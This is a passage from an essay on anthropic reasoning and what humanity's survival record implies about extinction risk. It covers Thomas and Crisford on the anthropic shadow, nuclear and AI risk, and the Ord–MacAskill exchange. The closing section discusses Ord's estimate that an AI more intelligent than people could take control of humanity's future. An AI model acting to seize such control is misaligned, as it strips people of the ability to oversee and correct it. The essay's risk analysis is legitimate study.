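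The same cancellation occurs for any number of eruptions k, because the chance that none was fatal is Q^k whatever the value of P. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about P from having survived them. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors would see if P were 1/2. Multiplying the observed frequency by 5.5 to estimate the true rate is an error, because it ignores how improbable survival would have been at such a high rate.

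Thomas adds a second character, Jill, to address the possible objection that Jack's position is special because he could not have discovered a fatal eruption. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars. She would exist even if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so she can clearly treat life's survival there as evidence. Jack and Jill can share all their information about eruptions and about each other. The only remaining difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how that could be relevant to volcanoes.

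Crisford (2022) had earlier reached the same conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an imagined game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player learned nothing from surviving, they would have no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. Yet players who keep it have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for those who switch. Jonas Moss objected that survivors should use only likelihoods that already assume their survival, but later withdrew the argument.

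Thomas applies the same reasoning to the 2019 models. The adjusted likelihood treats the fact that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers as background, although this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. It also leaves out the fact that observers had appeared by now. With both facts included, the likelihood is

e^(−mt) × F(t),

where F(t) is the chance that observers appear within t years if the species lasts that long. F(t) does not depend on the extinction rate, so it drops out when one rate is compared with another, and the original ceiling returns in all four models. In the fixed-time example, e^(−1) was the chance of surviving the last 10,000 years. The chance of surviving the first 190,000 is e^(−19), and multiplying the two gives e^(−20) again.

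Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect argument from planet formation also becomes unnecessary. Thomas calculates from our region of space's 13.7 billion years of survival that τ is above about 4.5 billion years. This is a stronger lower bound than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion years at the same 5% standard.

### Whether existence counts as evidence

Thomas's algebra is sound, and Crisford's game shows what people would lose by ignoring it. One can still dispute whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes a parallel argument about the origin of life that depends on the same point. The selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why there is any life.

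The rules for such reasoning are still unsettled. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two well-known rules. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence supports hypotheses that made it more likely. Survival then counts as evidence, and Crisford finds no anthropic shadow. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a reference class of observers, and the result can depend on who is in that class.

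Crisford could restore the anthropic shadow only by making two assumptions. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets, so that some species reach our age at any extinction rate. The second is that the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their history as we are. Everyone in that class has a long survival record, so having one is no evidence about the extinction rate. If the class also includes observers in younger species, a long record is again evidence of a low rate. This wider class can still raise the estimated risk, but through the doomsday argument, which would affect Jill as much as Jack.

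Little supports the narrow class apart from the result it produces. Crisford notes that Bostrom himself distrusts anthropic conclusions that depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines the probability that a person exists with the probability of being that person among all observers. They argue that the choice of class makes no substantive difference if the class is large enough for the question. A class confined to species as old as ours looks too small for a question about how long species last.

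In 2020, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that *The Precipice* makes no active use of anthropic reasoning, but that some of its claims might be vulnerable if certain theories of it are true. The narrow reference class would weaken those claims most, since it would make the survival record useless as evidence about natural risk. Taking the existence of observers for granted, as the 2019 models do, need not change the estimates much. If observers appear by a single chance step, however slow, the less strict ceiling on natural extinction risk rises only from about 0.1% to 0.2% a century.

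## What the survival record says about new dangers such as AI

Even if survivors can treat their survival as evidence, it tells them only about the dangers they have faced. Humanity spent almost all of its 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so it could have been very safe for all that time and be in serious danger now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore apply their upper limit only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history.

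When the extinction rate varies, the chance of surviving is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly rates over the whole period. This chance falls to 0.1 when H reaches about 2.3, so the survival record limits only the total. If that total is spread evenly over 200,000 years, it gives the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. If almost all of it has built up since 1945, the rate since then would be about 2.8% a year. Our survival is equally probable in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which is right.

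### What short records rule out

For a new danger, the relevant survival record starts when the danger does. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. For a relative likelihood L of 0.1, the formula used for natural risk, m = ln(1/L)/t, gives an extinction rate of 2.3/81, or 2.8% a year. Chatbots have been in wide use for four years, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the same formula gives 2.3/4, or 0.58 a year. At rates this high, the chance of extinction within a year is noticeably lower than the rate, and here it is 1 − e^(−0.58), or 44%.

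| Danger | Length of record | Yearly risk with relative likelihood 0.1 | Yearly risk with relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 200,000 years | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | 2.8% | 16% |
| Widely used chatbots | 4 years | 44% | 97% |

The limits on the risk from new dangers are nearly useless. A risk of 2.8% a year comes to 94% a century, so the nuclear record is evidence only against the view that extinction within a century is almost certain. If the risk were 50% a century, we would still have had a 57% chance of surviving until now.

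Surviving for 81 years favours a negligible nuclear risk over one of 2.8% a year by ten to one. The short record for new dangers can't reassure us as the long record for asteroids does, but that isn't evidence that the new risks are high. In an interview with Fitch about *The Precipice*, Ord said that the benefits of technology have far exceeded its everyday risks, but that there have not yet been enough generations of technological progress for us to know what its once-a-century disasters look like.

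The long survival record is slightly reassuring about new dangers that would harm people in the same ways as old ones. People with simple tools lived through glacial cycles and very large eruptions, so a nuclear winter would have to be harsher than those to cause extinction. The record is less reassuring about deliberate harm. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that natural pathogens kill their hosts only insofar as this helps them spread, whereas a weapon's designers might be trying to kill everyone. This is one reason he put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, more than 300 times his figure for natural ones.

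Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a nuclear example to show how far human-made risk might exceed natural risk. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000, more than four times the most cautious ceiling on natural risk.

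Much here depends on the assumption of one in a thousand. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow. 1962 was also an unusually dangerous year. But both figures are far below 2.8%, so our survival is no argument against them.

### Dangers that grow

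Another reason four years of chatbots is a poor test of AI is that the systems keep changing. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. It has found that this length has been doubling every several months.

A model that can do ten times as much work is not necessarily ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, since the risk also depends on what the model pursues, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Ord made a related point in a July 2026 interview (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*), saying that even if METR's trend continues exactly, nobody knows what task length would amount to artificial general intelligence. But the measurements do show that coming to no harm from the models of 2023 is not a test of the more capable models of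 2026.

Suppose a danger grew exponentially, with its yearly rate doubling every decade. Most of the total H would then come from the last few decades, however long the record. For a rate growing as e^(bt), the total to date is about the current rate divided by b, and doubling every decade makes b about 0.07. Setting the total at 2.3 gives a current rate of 0.16 a year. The 200,000 years of human survival would therefore be strong evidence only against current rates above 16% a year.

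If a hazard grows exponentially, a long past also no longer suggests a long future. Ord derived the connection between the two from a constant but unknown hazard rate. He shows that it also holds for a hazard that rises as a fixed power of time, such as its square, if the observer is suitably uncertain about its scale. Long survival is evidence that the scale is small, and this lowers the estimated hazard faster than the passage of time raises it. With exponential growth, the two effects eventually balance. The chance of survival, averaged over the uncertainty about scale, then falls in proportion to e^(−bt), where b is the hazard's growth rate, and the effective hazard rate settles at b instead of declining towards zero. In the example of a hazard that doubles every decade, the effective rate would never drop below about 7% a year.

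Ord suggests that people do not have longer futures the longer they have lived because their risk of death rises exponentially in later life. Nobody has shown that the extinction risk from AI rises this way, and better safeguards could reduce it. But anyone who infers future safety from past safety has to give a reason to think the risk grows more slowly than exponentially.

### Dangers that come once

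All these calculations treat risk as accumulating year by year. This suits what Ord calls state risks, which last as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, such as living within reach of asteroids or keeping large nuclear arsenals. Transition risks come from moving to a new condition, and the arrival of AI more capable than people is the obvious candidate. As Fitch puts it in a question to Ord, we need to deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

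Evidence about the risk of a transition comes from the number of similar transitions humanity has survived, not the number of years. If each transition of a certain kind has a chance q of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − q)^n. With no earlier transition to superhuman AI, n is zero and the expression equals 1 for every q below 1, so the record cannot show whether the transition is safe or very dangerous. Counting agriculture, industrialisation and nuclear weapons as three earlier cases would rule out only values of q above 54%, using a relative likelihood cutoff of 0.1, and it is doubtful that the invention of farming belongs in the same class.

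Ord told Fitch that measuring a chance of about 1% might take a thousand trials, with ten or so bad outcomes among them. Existential risks allow no such trials, because none could follow the first bad outcome. He therefore relies instead on what he calls evidential probabilities, which are judgements based on the best available evidence, and he admits that these are less certain and can lead to overreaction.

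### The exchange between Ord and MacAskill

Gott's argument returned at this point as a way to set a starting probability where no record exists. The philosopher William MacAskill's Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) prompted this use, and Ord replied in the comments.

MacAskill calls a time influential if someone who cares about the long-run future would want extra resources spent then rather than at other times. Our time would be exceptional if either of two views is true. The first is that extinction risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level. The second is that some technology, most likely AI, will soon let whoever controls it fix civilisation's values for good, which MacAskill calls value lock-in. He thought either would be an extraordinary coincidence. If civilisation can expect a million more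 centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is one in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth of them are candidates. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and a ratio of 100 already counts as decisive. His own final probability was between 0.1% and 1%.

Ord answered that the result depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was wrong. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, so an early occurrence prevents a later one, and the prior probability should decline over time instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. If every constant chance per period was equally credible at the outset and the event has not happened in n periods, its chance in the next is 1/(n+2). After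 2,000 centuries, this is about 1 in 2,000. He remarked that Gott's argument leads to the same kind of prior, and the result is nearly the same as Gott's 1 in 2,001.

He then measured human history by the number of people who have lived instead of by time. Roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so a century today accounts for far more of that history than an average century. The chance of a pivotal event this century then becomes about 1 in 20. A different standard prior, which Ord slightly preferred, halves both this figure and the earlier one. Another commenter counted years of life lived and got between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7.

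A hundredfold rise caused only by a change of units is troubling. Counting people makes no sense for asteroids, which arrive at the same rate however many of us there are. It is more reasonable for inventions, because people make them. The result is not a probability of extinction in either case, because Ord's pivotal event could also be a lock-in that humanity survives.

MacAskill said he felt as if someone were pulling a rabbit out of a hat. One of his several specific objections was that the answer depends on when the count begins. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 100 if the count starts with civilisation, about 100 centuries ago, and about 1 in 20,000 if it starts with the genus *Homo*. Ord agreed that a vague starting point is a problem, but said it matters less if you count people instead of centuries, because early populations were so small.

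MacAskill also tried the rule on other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 1/2 chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their probabilities would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the strongest. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives when the total population is known. He meant it for cases where the future population is radically uncertain, or where one occurrence rules out any later one.

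The objection about overlapping hypotheses seems to me the most damaging to any mechanical use of the rule.

Laplace's rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of any values, a lock-in of Kantian values and a lock-in of fascist values, although the first includes the other two. Applying the rule to enough specific lock-ins would make it almost certain that at least one will happen this century. Ord accepted the problem and proposed first judging, for each kind of event, the period in which one would have expected it to have an even chance of happening, then using the rule only to update that judgement as time passes. This removes the inconsistency but makes the answer depend on a judgement about the particular event, which neither Laplace's rule nor Gott's can provide.

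Ord's own objection was that MacAskill's prior seemed to make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence, only because it assumed that civilisation would probably last a very long time. MacAskill later said that he had stated the prior badly. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) restates it as the chance that we are among the most influential people ever *and* that an astronomical number of people will live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. The restated prior no longer makes extinction itself improbable, but it counts against the combination in which people today can do an exceptional amount about the danger and a vast future follows if they succeed.

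Near the end of the exchange, a reader asked how likely it was under Ord's prior that the pivotal century had already passed, and Ord answered that the probability was quite high. The prior gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that none of the 2,000 centuries so far would have been pivotal. Ord said this "reflects poorly on the prior" but does not quite rule it out. MacAskill suggested that this survival record should therefore shift anyone unsure which prior to use towards those with a very low chance per century. Ord had argued that such a person should still end up with a substantial probability, but he conceded that this shift might reduce or eliminate the effect.

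Both sides of that last argument treat the earlier centuries as trials of the same event, but nobody in the Stone Age could have built an AI that caused a lock-in. The absence of a pivotal event in those centuries is therefore weak evidence against one now, and the figure of 1 in 2,000 is equally weak evidence that its probability is low. MacAskill seems to have changed his view since. 80,000 Hours (2025) titled one chapter of a podcast episode first released in March 2025 "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

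### Ord's estimate for AI

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI, 10% over the next hundred years, rested on a different kind of reasoning. He explained it to Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 as the product of two judgements. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity in that time, and a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future:

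0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The first number could be based on at least some expert opinion. Ord mentioned to Fitch a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. There is less evidence for the second number. Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because of their mental abilities, and that a more intelligent system would take away this advantage. He was also worried because the people working on how to give AI systems the right goals had found it harder than expected, and some of them were among the most prominent people raising concerns.

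Someone who accepts all this could still put the second number at 2%, for a total of 1%, and no survival record would settle the disagreement. Ord did not claim much precision. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning in the book that the figures are there "to show the right order of magnitude".

The 10% is Ord's judgement from 2020. In his 2024 talk he said that none of his main estimates had "moved that far", and that changes in AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk overall. He thought language models had made one part of the problem easier, because they learn much about human values from what people have written. The difficulty now is to make them care about those values. Language models were also not inherently agents, unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book, though he expected people to build agents out of them.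 Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies had started to race each other.

AI agents have since arrived. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed them as "slop" in October 2025 and was calling them "alien tools" two months later.

By July 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. These dates imply a probability of more than 50%, though probably not above 90%, for something close to the first of his two numbers. If the second were still 20%, the product would lie between 10% and 18%, but Ord did not give this estimate himself. He now favours a moratorium on superintelligence,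 and his case does not depend on a risk as high as 10%. He argues that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.
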